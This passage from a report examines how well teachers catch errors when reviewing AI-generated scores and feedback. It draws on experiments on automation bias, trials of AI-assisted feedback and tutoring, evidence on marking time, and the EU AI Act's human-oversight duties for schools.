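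A small increase in *w* matters this much because there are nine right scores for every wrong one. Review improves accuracy only if *w* is below *ed*/(1 − *e*), which is 5.6% in this example. Reviewers have to be more careful about changing scores when the software is more accurate, because this limit is lower. It falls to about 1% if the software gets only 2% of scores wrong.

This is a real risk, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found with 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. The participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of saying only "good job". They saw some examples without AI and others with a judgement from GPT-4, which the researchers arranged to be right 80% of the time. These are the tutors' results:

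| | No AI | AI judgement | AI judgement with written reasons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tutors wrong where the AI was wrong | 52% | 66% | 75% |
| Tutors wrong where the AI was right | 25% | 21% | 16% |
| Tutors right overall | 70% | 70% | 73% |

When the tutors could see the AI's judgement, they corrected 34% of its errors but changed 20.6% of its correct judgements to wrong ones. By the formula, their review raised the error rate from 20% for the AI alone to about 30% (0.20 × 0.66 + 0.80 × 0.206).

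Without any AI, the tutors got 52% of the same kind of examples wrong, as the first column shows. Seeing the AI's wrong judgement raised that by 14 percentage points, so most of the mistakes that looked like blind trust would probably have happened anyway. Some may also have been reasonable disagreements, since even the two experienced tutors who helped set the right answers did not always agree.

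Across both groups, written reasons made people more likely to accept the AI's judgement whether it was right or wrong, as in the earlier example of 100 scores. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, and tutors took about 10 seconds per example instead of 6.

The people recruited online did slightly better than the tutors, with 74% right when they saw the AI's judgement alone. They did better because they followed the AI more often, but they caught only about a quarter of its errors. A school that chose reviewers by overall accuracy alone would pick the group that was worse at catching the AI's errors.

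### Which errors people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of how well people catch errors, though not with teachers. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers analysed the last seven, four of which were wrong.

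Participants caught 82% of the figures with a simple copying error, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for valid figures. Teachers checking essay and exam scores probably also miss more of the errors that require understanding. It is easier to see that the criterion scores don't add up to the total than to notice that an answer uses the right vocabulary but explains nothing, which was one of the errors AlGhamdi found on the Saudi exam.

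Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other participants, but also fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. In schools, approving a score usually takes one click, while overriding it requires a new score and perhaps a note and a new comment. Replacing the note with a menu of common reasons would keep most of its value and reduce the extra work of overriding a score. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people find errors and another correct them.

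Two other conditions made little difference. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy, but it was only £0.75. Starting with three wrong figures did not make participants noticeably more alert later, so a few early mistakes may not be enough to make reviewers more careful.

Participants who had been sceptical of AI in an earlier survey caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. They might not be more accurate with better software. Suppose a sceptical reviewer fixes 70% of wrong scores and wrongly changes 15% of correct ones, while a trusting reviewer fixes 50% and wrongly changes 5%. If four in seven scores are wrong, as in this experiment, the sceptical reviewer leaves 24% wrong and the trusting reviewer 31%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptical reviewer leaves 16.5% wrong and the trusting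 reviewer 9.5%.

Time pressure probably also influences teachers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a time limit.

The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate led an expert to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Time limits did not make this more frequent, but they made the resulting errors larger and increased the AI's influence, which even without time limits was almost as strong as that of the expert's own earlier estimate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

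Researchers measure this pull with the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. The teacher who moved from 14 to 12 after seeing a 10 covered two of the four points, so the weight was 0.5. Moving towards advice can be sensible, because the average of two independent estimates is often more accurate than either one. It becomes a problem when people give bad advice as much weight as good advice.

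### Why approval rates mislead

Agilix Labs reported that unedited approvals had risen from 48% to 63% but gave no error rate, so the rise could reflect either better software or weaker checking.

These invented figures show both possibilities, each for 100 suggested grades:

| | Right grades suggested | Right grades approved | Wrong grades approved | Total approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At launch | 50 | 40 | 8 | 48 |
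| Later, with better software | 73 | 59 | 4 | 63 |
| Later, with weaker checking | 50 | 40 | 23 | 63 |

The vendor would report 63% in both later cases, and in both, teachers approve 80% of the correct grades, as they did at launch. The number of wrong grades that teachers approve falls by half if the software has improved, but nearly triples if teachers have become less careful.

Other changes could also raise the approval rate. Teachers who disliked the tool may have stopped using it, leaving those more inclined to approve its grades. Teachers may also have started using it for simpler assignments. To separate these explanations, Agilix Labs could have people mark a random sample of the work without seeing the suggested grades, then report how many of the approved grades were wrong in each period.

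### Marking before seeing the score

The most direct way to prevent anchoring is to hide the automated score until the teacher has entered their own. The closest test comes from medicine. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professionals to mark brief disturbances in sleep recordings, with AI help available either from the start or only after they had finished their own marking.

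Participants counted the disturbances more accurately when they saw the AI afterwards, but this took longer, and most preferred to have help from the start. The group was small, and the researchers compared the results with the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which favours anyone who agrees with the AI.

Having teachers mark before they see the automated score also loses most of the time that automated scoring is meant to save. It is best suited to audit samples and to borderline scripts in important exams. The software should keep the teacher's first mark so that the school can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far teachers move from their own mark towards the automated score. If they nearly always move all the way, the second step, in which they revise their mark, adds little independent judgement.

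This remedy can also raise *w*. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that methods that make people think harder about AI advice can make them accept wrong advice less often but reject right advice more often. When the teacher and the software disagree, the teacher should go back to the student's work before deciding which score to keep.

An empty score box is a weaker version of the same idea, and it doesn't hide an anchor shown elsewhere on the screen. The Greek teachers had to enter their own mark, but they had already seen the 5. An empty box may still be better than an "approve" button, though none of these experiments compared the two.

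Showing teachers the evidence but hiding the AI's score is more promising. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were factually correct. Search results and selected evidence raised their accuracy to 73%, while the AI's judgements and confidence scores did not significantly improve it. For an essay, the tool would highlight the sentences relevant to each criterion and show its proposed level only after the teacher has chosen one.

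Such designs can take longer to use without improving accuracy, however. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI systems that recommend an answer with one built around hypotheses. The recommendations led people to require less evidence before making a positive decision, while the hypothesis design had no significant effect on how much they required. But people took an average of 48.5 seconds with the hypothesis design, compared with 28.9 with the fastest recommendation design, and were no more accurate with it.

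### Training and second markers

General lessons about AI have had mixed results. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), a lesson did not improve people's accuracy on a ranking task. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used AI for a science task, at least in the short term, but that task is different from checking scores. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a tutorial led people who had overestimated their own ability to rely on AI more appropriately, but led those who had underestimated themselves to rely on it less appropriately.

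Training on a tool's specific errors seems more useful, but there is little direct evidence for it yet. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, argues that a general warning is not enough and that teachers need to see how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong. *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (2026), a registered trial, could test this. Under its plan, 300 teachers would get three weeks of training in checking AI output, while 300 others learned to use different digital tools. Both groups would then mark work with AI recommendations of varying strictness. The trial was due to end in June 2026, and its registry entry lists no results.

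A department could spend half an hour going through ten errors from its own audit, such as a valid method that the software rejected or a crossed-out answer that it counted. It should measure both *w* and *d* before and after the session, because teachers who have just seen ten mistakes may start changing correct scores.

A second marker helps most if they haven't seen any earlier mark. The Greek teachers left much of the error in place even when they thought the score was a colleague's, so a second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's score may well do the same.

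The school also needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose two reviewers each fix 50% of wrong scores and spoil 3% of right ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. With software that gets 10% of scores wrong, the results would be:

| Rule | Final error |
|---|---:|
| One reviewer | 7.7% |
| Two reviewers, change the score if either objects | 7.8% |
| Two reviewers, change the score only if both object | 7.6% |
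| Two reviewers, with a third person who settles every disagreement correctly | 2.6% |

Adding a second reviewer helps very little under the two simple rules. Changing a score when either reviewer objects fixes more errors but makes more correct scores wrong, while requiring both to object has the opposite effects. Nearly all of the gain comes from the third person, who would have to look at about 10% of the scores. That result is optimistic because it assumes the third person is always right, which no real marker is, and because two reviewers who see the same automated score are likely to miss some of the same errors.

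Using another AI as the second marker is cheaper, but it suits some tasks better than others. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), disagreement between AI markers was a useful sign of error for structured questions with a single right answer, but it gave almost no useful information for essays.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

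A school can measure *d* and *w* by mixing known errors into a set of scores and having teachers review them. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading planted items throughout a task, not only at the beginning. A practical test could work like this:

1. Choose 400 answers from past students and remove the names. No current student's result should depend on the test.
2. Have two experienced teachers mark every answer without seeing an automated score, and replace any answer on which they can't agree.
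3. Attach the right score to 360 answers and a wrong score to 40. Copy the kinds of error that the software really makes, and include scores that are too high as well as too low.
4. Divide the answers among eight teachers, with 50 each, on the normal review screen. Spread the work over several weeks. Teachers should know that the school runs such tests, but not which answers are part of one.
5. Count the wrong scores that teachers fixed and the right scores that they spoiled.

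Keeping the wrong scores at a realistic 10% means that teachers have to review many right ones, but this is worth the effort. If half of the scores were wrong, teachers would probably notice and check more carefully than usual. The 360 right scores are also used to estimate *w*.

Suppose the teachers fix 20 of the 40 wrong scores and spoil 11 of the 360 right ones. This gives *d* = 50%, *w* = 3.1% and a final error of about 7.8%. With a test of this size, the true figure could plausibly be between about 5.5% and 10%, so the school would have only modest evidence that review lowers the software's 10% error rate. The range would be wider if the teachers differed greatly from one another. Each teacher also sees only about five planted errors, which is far too few to rank individuals, so the school should use the test to judge its review process instead.

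The school should also report the results by type of error. Suppose half of the 40 planted errors were obvious and half were subtle, and teachers fixed 16 of the obvious ones and 4 of the subtle ones, which is half of the total. If an audit then shows that four-fifths of the software's real errors are subtle, teachers would fix only 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%, or 32%, of the errors in practice. The final error would rise to about 9.6%, and review would be achieving very little.

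On a scale with many marks, a count of fixed scores misses partial corrections. If the fair mark is 8, raising a 5 to a 7 improves the score but leaves it wrong. The school can instead compare the average distance from the fair mark before and after review, as Goulas and colleagues did, provided the comparison includes scores that were right before teachers changed them.

A school can test how much the automated score influences teachers' marks by having a few other teachers mark the same answers without seeing it. If those teachers also give full marks to an empty explanation that uses the right words, hiding the software's score won't help, and the department needs to agree on what the rubric means. If they mark the explanation correctly but teachers who see the automated score accept full marks, the school could try having teachers mark answers before they see the score.

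## Effects on students' work and teachers' time

Students revise their essays better when the person giving feedback can draw on AI suggestions. Trials have hardly tested whether students also benefit from having a person check the AI. Teachers may save less time than vendors suggest, since the one trial that logged marking time found no saving.

### What each comparison can show

A trial can compare AI feedback that a teacher has reviewed with no feedback, with a teacher working alone, or with the same AI and no teacher. Only the comparison with unreviewed AI isolates what the review adds. These invented essay scores out of 100 show why:

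| | Course A | Course B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No feedback | 50 | 50 |
| Teacher alone | 60 | 60 |
| AI alone | 66 | 58 |
| AI with teacher review | 67 | 67 |

In both courses, AI feedback with teacher review beats teacher feedback alone by 7 points and no feedback by 17. A trial without an AI-only group would find the same results in both. But compared with AI feedback alone, review adds 9 points in Course B and only 1 in Course A, where the teacher's time might do more good elsewhere.

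Trials often leave that group out. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* cites an experiment in which AI feedback improved middle-school students' revisions and motivation compared with no feedback, and another in which ChatGPT's feedback improved writing more than fixed, prewritten comments did. These results show that AI feedback can be better than very little feedback.

It is also hard to predict how well the AI would do alone. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors on questions from the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Average gains were equivalent, with the AI tutors' gains 0.58 percentage points lower (plausible range 2.18 lower to 1.03 higher), but human tutors were ahead of the AI average in all three verbal areas. *Generative AI offers more but students revise less* (2026) found that students revised their essays less after AI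 feedback than after teacher feedback, and concluded that good feedback is not enough if students don't engage with it.

### Economics essays with and without AI suggestions

The FeedbackWriter trial compared feedback that teaching assistants gave with and without AI suggestions. It ran from January to April 2025 in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Students wrote two essays and revised each one after feedback, which produced 1,366 drafts. The researchers randomly assigned the assistants, along with their class sections, to work with or without AI suggestions on the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second. All the assistants had the same rubrics and stock comments, though those without AI had to open a spreadsheet to see them.

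Average scores rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the revision with AI suggestions, and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjustment for first-draft quality and other differences, the advantage of AI suggestions was 5 percentage points, or roughly two more of the 35 rubric items. The researchers report an effect size of 0.50 standard deviations, which they compare to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile.

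That comparison probably overstates the gain. Final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so 5 points is about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. The published 0.50 presumably uses a narrower spread, such as the variation left after the adjustments. The smaller gain is still useful for one round of comments.

Students probably revised better mainly because they received fuller feedback. With AI suggestions, assistants wrote an average of 286 words per essay instead of 157. In an automated rating, 89% of their critical comments gave students something to act on, compared with 76% without AI. Accuracy hardly differed, at 98% with AI and 96% without. Revisions were also about half a percentage point better for each of the AI's critical comments that assistants used, but this is only a correlation because the assistants chose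 which comments to use.

Students who received AI-assisted feedback did not learn measurably more economics. The day after the revision was due, all students could take a quiz for extra credit. The markers did not know which feedback each student had received. After adjustment, the AI-assisted group scored 0.7 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The group's unadjusted average was higher, at 59% against 56%, because fewer of its quizzes came from the second assignment, where scores were about 35 points lower.

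The adjustment also held the quality of the revised essay constant. This could hide some learning that came from revising well, but only a little, because a revision that scored 5 points higher predicted less than half a point more on the quiz. The researchers suggest that one revision gives students too little practice with each idea. If so, several rounds of feedback over a term might produce a gain that one round does not.

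#### Eleven sections

The trial had 354 students, but everyone in a section received the same kind of feedback at the same time, so only the 11 sections were assigned independently. Swapping the groups helped a good deal because every assistant worked both with and without AI, so a strict assistant could not lower the scores of just one group.

Still, the published result looks more certain than the design allows. The researchers report that a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. But there are only 462 ways to divide 11 sections into groups of six and five, so a test based on the random assignment could not give a probability below 1 in 462. The analysis also allowed for some assistants' students scoring higher than others', but not for the AI helping some assistants more than others. Results could differ with another 11 assistants.

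Another possible bias would make the AI's benefit look smaller than it was. Assistants who used AI on the first essay may have copied some features of its feedback when they worked without it on the second, which would have improved the comparison group's feedback.

#### The same model suggested and scored

GPT-4o both drafted the suggestions and scored the essays. The main risk is that it misreads a rubric item, flags something as missing, and then gives credit when the student adds it, even though an expert might see no improvement. A scoring bias toward its own prose is a smaller concern because the students wrote the essays themselves.

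GPT-4o's marks matched an expert's on about 85% of the rubric items in a sample of 60 essays, and two newer models matched about as often. This is reassuring about the scores in general, but the researchers report only one overall figure, which does not show whether GPT-4o scored essays more leniently when they had been revised with its own suggestions.

GPT-4o differed from the expert on about five items per essay, while the measured gain was only about two items. Scoring bias could explain the whole gain only if GPT-4o gave undeserved credit for about two more items per essay in the AI group than in the other group. That seems unlikely, though a smaller bias could have exaggerated the benefit. An expert could find out whether it did by scoring revised essays from both groups without knowing which group each essay came from.

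#### What the overrides show

The University of Michigan press release *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026) presented the assistants' corrections as evidence that human oversight is important. The assistants overrode 11.3% of the AI's judgements, though a much smaller share on the second assignment, which had clearer rubrics. But no students received the AI's comments without review, so the trial can't show whether the corrections led to better revisions, or whether AI could replace the assistants. The researchers call for a comparison with AI-only feedback.

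### Tutors who approved every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a mathematics trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools in Britain. When a student got a question wrong on Eedi's learning platform, they received either a prewritten hint or an online chat. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages. In others LearnLM drafted them, and a tutor approved, edited or replaced each one.

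| | Prewritten hint | Tutor alone | AI with tutor review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Students did 5.5 percentage points better on the next topic with the reviewed AI than with the tutor alone, but the plausible range is from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers, who work for Google and Eedi, estimate a 93.6% probability that the advantage is real. The result is promising, but a larger trial could easily change it.

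Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's messages unedited. Of their edits, 44% adjusted the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had understood or lost patience. Another 20% changed the tone, for example by greeting a student whom the tutor had helped before. When the tutors later reviewed the messages they had edited, they found only five factual errors. They did not review the messages they had approved unedited, so the review could not find errors they had missed in those. Even so, the tutors seem to have contributed mostly by judging how to respond to students, especially frustrated ones, and only occasionally by correcting errors.

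A second, much larger trial is planned to involve 1,200 students in four groups over a full term, with an independent standardised test at the end, according to its public registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*. Eedi's *Launched* said results would come in summer 2026. It lists three questions: whether AI tutoring works at scale, whether giving the AI more information about the student helps, and what AI adds to human tutoring. The list does not include what human review adds to AI.

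### Automated feedback with and without human graders in Brazil

The largest experiment with an AI-only group used much older software. *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2020) describes this 2019 experiment, which covered 178 public schools and about 19,000 final-year students in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The students were preparing for the essay in the national secondary-school exam, which many universities use for admission. The researchers randomly assigned 55 schools to automated feedback, 55 to automated feedback plus human graders, and 68 to neither.

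Students in both software groups wrote up to five practice essays online. The program immediately flagged features such as spelling mistakes and informal language, and placed the essay on a five-level quality bar. In the AI-only schools, it also showed a predicted score and comments from a database. In the other schools, the program did not show its score, and students received a score and comments about three days later from a grader, whom the software provider paid about $0.85 per essay.

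Both versions raised essay scores by 0.094 standard deviations compared with schools that had neither. The researchers estimate that this would close about 9% of the gap between public and private schools. The versions with and without graders differed by only 0.006 standard deviations. The gains were similar even on the part of the essay where students propose a solution to a social problem, which seems hard for software to judge (0.16 with graders and 0.14 without).

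The experiment does not rule out a useful contribution from the graders. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 standard deviations in favour of the AI-only version to 0.09 in favour of the version with graders. If it were 0.09, the graders would have added nearly as much as the average effect of either version.

Unlike a teacher reviewing automated scores, the graders marked each essay without seeing the automated score, and their score replaced it. They also did not know the students. The students' own teachers remained involved in both groups, and students discussed roughly 35% more essays with them than students in the comparison schools did. Ferman and colleagues think teachers probably made up for some of the weaknesses of the AI-only version. The experiment therefore compares two ways of supporting a teacher and does not show what happens without one.

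Many students also never saw the grader's work. About 70% of those who submitted the first essay came back for the human grade, but only half did for the last one. Those who read the comments may have valued them, since students in schools with graders were 6 percentage points more likely than students in comparison schools to call their feedback very useful. The increase in AI-only schools was 1 point, which could be chance. Even so, essay scores were no higher in the schools with graders.

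J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, says the state used the results to justify buying the AI-only version from 2020. That version could reach close to 30,000 students a year. Human grades on five essays for that many students would cost about $127,500 at $0.85 an essay, plus the expense of hiring and supervising graders. Saving that money was reasonable because there was no sign that human grading added a benefit.

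The result may not apply to current tools. The 2019 software chose its comments from a database, while a language model can write about the particular essay. A human might have less to add if the comments are better, but more to correct if they contain convincing mistakes. Part of the gain may also have come from practice, because students in both software groups averaged about 6.3 practice essays, compared with 4.9 in the comparison schools.

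Later research comes close to the missing comparison. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* cites two 2025 studies in which middle-school students did better in mathematics with both human and AI tutoring than with AI tutoring alone. The human tutors taught students, which involves more than checking the software's output. The paper also cites work in mathematics and coding where human-revised feedback was technically better than unrevised AI feedback. Better feedback may help students, but the economics trial shows that a gain on one measure does not guarantee a gain on another.

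### Dashboards that send help sooner

Trials of classroom dashboards test another use of teachers' time. Students work on tutoring software that marks their answers and gives hints, while the teacher watches for anyone who needs help from a person.

In the best-known experiment, Kenneth Holstein and two colleagues gave teachers in middle schools near Pittsburgh smart glasses called Lumilo. *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019) describes how they designed the glasses with teachers. According to The Hechinger Report's *The psychological impact of student surveillance on learning*, teachers saw information hovering above each child's head and could tap in the air for more detail. The glasses reported on students' learning and behaviour, and alerted teachers to situations that the tutoring software was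 poorly suited to handle.

The experiment involved 286 students in 18 classrooms, taught by 8 teachers. Students learned more when their teachers had these reports than they did in ordinary lessons with the same software. They also learned more than students whose teachers had monitoring support without the advanced analysis, so the novelty of wearing glasses is unlikely to explain the gain. Because only 8 teachers took part, the size of the effect in other schools is uncertain.

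The benefit most likely came from helping the right students sooner, since teachers using the glasses were not required to correct the software's marks. This is still oversight, because the teacher steps in where the software is failing a student. But the result gives no reason to expect the same benefit from approving scores after the lesson. The benefit also depends on the software correctly identifying who is struggling, because a false alert sends the teacher to a child who is doing fine while another child waits.

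Researchers who tracked teachers moving around classrooms with AI tutors found that a visit may benefit a student immediately, but that teachers struggled to meet every student's needs. In ten classrooms, Karumbaiah, Borchers and colleagues (2023) recorded where teachers looked, whose data they opened and which students they visited. They noted that little was known about how tools that direct teachers' attention affect what teachers notice.

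It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. According to a conference abstract published by NC State (2026), there is less evidence on whether the gains from a teacher's help continue after the lesson. A larger test of glasses like Holstein's may take a while. IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) records a grant of nearly $2 million to Carnegie Mellon University, but the grant is for developing and piloting a new tool, and the project runs until June 2027.

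### How much time teachers save

*AI-Marking Assistant* (Craig, Selig and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving of about 40% in marking time over 60 submissions in a small pilot at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China. Four people marked short posts about technology. ChatGPT 3.5 drafted a mark out of 10 and a comment, which the marker could edit before submitting. The submitted marks and comments then served as examples for the AI's later drafts.

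The timings behind that figure are hard to believe. Markers supposedly took 4.4 seconds for each of the first ten submissions and 1.6 seconds for each of the last ten. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about seven words in 1.6 seconds. Even without AI, markers supposedly took about four seconds per submission, which is too short to read a post and write a comment.

The table may have the wrong unit, or the timer may have covered only part of the work. If the figures are correct, the markers were approving drafts without reading the students' answers. The averages for submissions 41 to 60 also can't include all four markers, because three of them marked only 40 submissions each. The pilot measured no effects on students.

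Here is how the result compares with other evidence on time, including two figures from earlier in the report:

| Evidence | Reported saving | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, 11 assistants | None | Software logs |
| Ferman and colleagues, software alone | 0.3 of about 6 hours of essay marking a week, possibly chance | Teacher survey |
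| Ferman and colleagues, software and graders | 0.5 of about 6 hours of essay marking a week, possibly chance | Teacher survey |
| Craig and colleagues, four markers | 40% | Implausibly short timings |
| Pensieve, a commercial marking platform | 65% | A formula |
| One Missouri teacher | About half the time spent on feedback | The teacher's own estimate |

The economics assistants thought the AI saved them time, and one called the work "much quicker", but the logs showed no reduction in time spent. The assistants wrote about 80% more feedback in the same time, so the work could still have been quicker for the amount they wrote. They said they spent much of that time checking suggestions one by one and editing comments. A department that wanted shorter hours could ask assistants to keep feedback at its old length, but the trial did not test whether students would still benefit.

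In Brazil, teachers whose schools had human graders reported working 1.2 fewer hours at home each week, out of about 6. Teachers whose schools had only the software reported almost no change. The 1.2-hour reduction could be due to chance, and teachers in the schools with graders were less likely to complete the survey. J-PAL says that teachers shifted hours from routine tasks to individual help, but the 2020 paper found little evidence that they divided their hours differently. Students reported more individual discussions, but these could have taken place during lessons.

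Among teachers with graders, 9% said they had far too little time to teach writing, compared with 23% in schools with neither version. Software alone made almost no difference to how rushed teachers felt.

Careful review saves less time than vendors hope because teachers still have to read each essay and check the AI's draft comment. Suppose a teacher spends five minutes reading and judging an essay and five minutes writing a comment. An AI draft might cut the writing to one minute but add two minutes of checking, which reduces the total from ten minutes to eight, a saving of 20%. Even if the draft needed no checking or editing, the saving could not exceed 50% while the teacher still read the essay as carefully as before. A school that hears of a larger saving should ask which part of the work teachers have stopped doing.

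AI can also save time if one person can supervise several conversations at once. In the British tutoring trial, 14 of the 17 tutors chose this as LearnLM's most useful feature. The researchers did not report how many students a tutor could supervise before the checking got worse.

### The missing trial for reading aloud

None of these trials involved reading tests that software scores from speech. The speech studies described earlier compared automated scores with human listeners' scores. They did not compare children whose teachers reviewed the results with children whose teachers didn't, so they can't show whether review improves a child's reading or puts more children in the right group.

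Because the software often marks correct readings as wrong, teacher review could plausibly matter more here than it did for the tutoring messages in Britain. A trial could give every school the same tool and randomly assign some to use its scores directly and others to have a teacher first listen to each recording that scored near a cut-off. Trained listeners would test all the children at the start, to see who was in the wrong group, and again after a term, to see who had improved. A third set of schools could use the scores directly and have teachers spend the time that review would have taken reading with children who need help. If those children improved the most, checking recordings would not be the best use of teachers' time, even if it made the scores more accurate.

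## Legal duties and appeals

From December 2027, schools in the European Union that use automated scores which count towards a grade or decide a student's placement will have to give reviewers the training and authority to overrule them. EU data protection law already restricts important decisions that no person has properly considered. England relies mostly on exam rules and guidance, and American states rely mostly on older laws about who sets a grade. None of these rules sets a minimum share of wrong scores that a reviewer must catch.

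### Which tools the EU counts as high-risk

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. The Act's Annex III, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a student should get, and monitoring students for cheating during tests. Tools that mark essays or test reading can fall under the second and third.

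The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026, separates summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps students improve as they learn.

| What the software does | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Proposes marks for tests, quizzes or exams that count towards a final grade | High-risk |
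| Writes end-of-unit reports that the teacher also uses to decide grades | High-risk |
| Recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | High-risk |
| Recommends a placement for a student with special educational needs | High-risk |
| Comments on drafts without affecting any grade | Not high-risk |
| Gives reading feedback that only the learner uses | Not high-risk |
| Averages marks that the student already has | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
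| Looks for inconsistencies in marks that teachers have already given | Exempt if a person reviews what it finds |

A tool in the first row is high-risk even if a teacher approves every mark. As the last row shows, software that marks work before a teacher approves it is high-risk, while software that checks a teacher's finished marks may be exempt. Having the teacher mark first also keeps the automated score from influencing their first judgement. But no exemption applies if the software profiles students, which means using their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. The Commission expects educational tools to do this often.

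Reading tests are harder to classify because the same score, such as 78 words correct per minute, is formative if only the child sees it and summative if it counts towards a report grade. The draft gives no example of a reading group within a class. Its examples of placement tools suggest that software recommending long-term special support would be high-risk, while software assigning children to groups that change every few weeks might not be.

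The draft may also be narrower than the law. Annex III covers learning outcomes "used to steer the learning process", yet the draft excludes adaptive software that adjusts the difficulty of lessons. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reported in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

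Whether a product counts as high-risk depends largely on how its supplier describes it. According to the general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding grading in the terms of service is not enough to avoid this classification if the company's advertising promotes the product for grading. A school can also change a product's classification. If it buys a tool meant only for comments on drafts and starts using the tool's rubric levels in final grades, it may take on the supplier's legal duties.

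Whatever a tool's risk class, schools are already barred from using it to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Reading software may measure a child's pauses and pitch, but a feature that inferred boredom or frustration from the child's voice would probably be illegal.

### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

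Products already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Products intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which should cover many tools sold to state schools. A private school could keep using an older product indefinitely. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quoted critics who expected companies to rush products out before the deadline to avoid the rules.

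It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside an existing marking tool would be a significant change. On the statistics projects Alexander tested, changing the model could move the class average by 38 points, which is a strong argument that it should count as one. A supplier might reply that the screens, rubric and purpose had not changed.

Schools already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. This duty covers every AI tool that staff use, including those that are not high-risk. Since the 2026 amendment, schools no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

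### What falls to the supplier and what to the school

The human oversight rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is mainly a design requirement for suppliers. A high-risk product must enable the reviewer to:

- understand what the software can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the software at all
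- stop the software safely.

Under the fourth item, a marking tool must let the teacher do more than approve a score. The first and third items would be hard to meet if the tool showed only a mark such as "45/100".

The school's own duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| Subject | Supplier | School |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Design the product so that people can oversee it | Choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
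| Instructions | Explain how to use and oversee the product | Follow the instructions |
| Errors | Enable reviewers to detect malfunctions | Monitor the tool, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it may present a serious risk |
| Records | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Students | Supply the information the school needs | Tell students that the school is using the system in decisions about them |
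| Registration | Register the product | If it is a public authority, avoid unregistered products |

Providing "support" is the most demanding of the school's duties, although the Act doesn't define the term. A teacher with 150 essays and one free hour has 24 seconds for each, which is too little time to read them, even if the teacher is trained and allowed to change any score.

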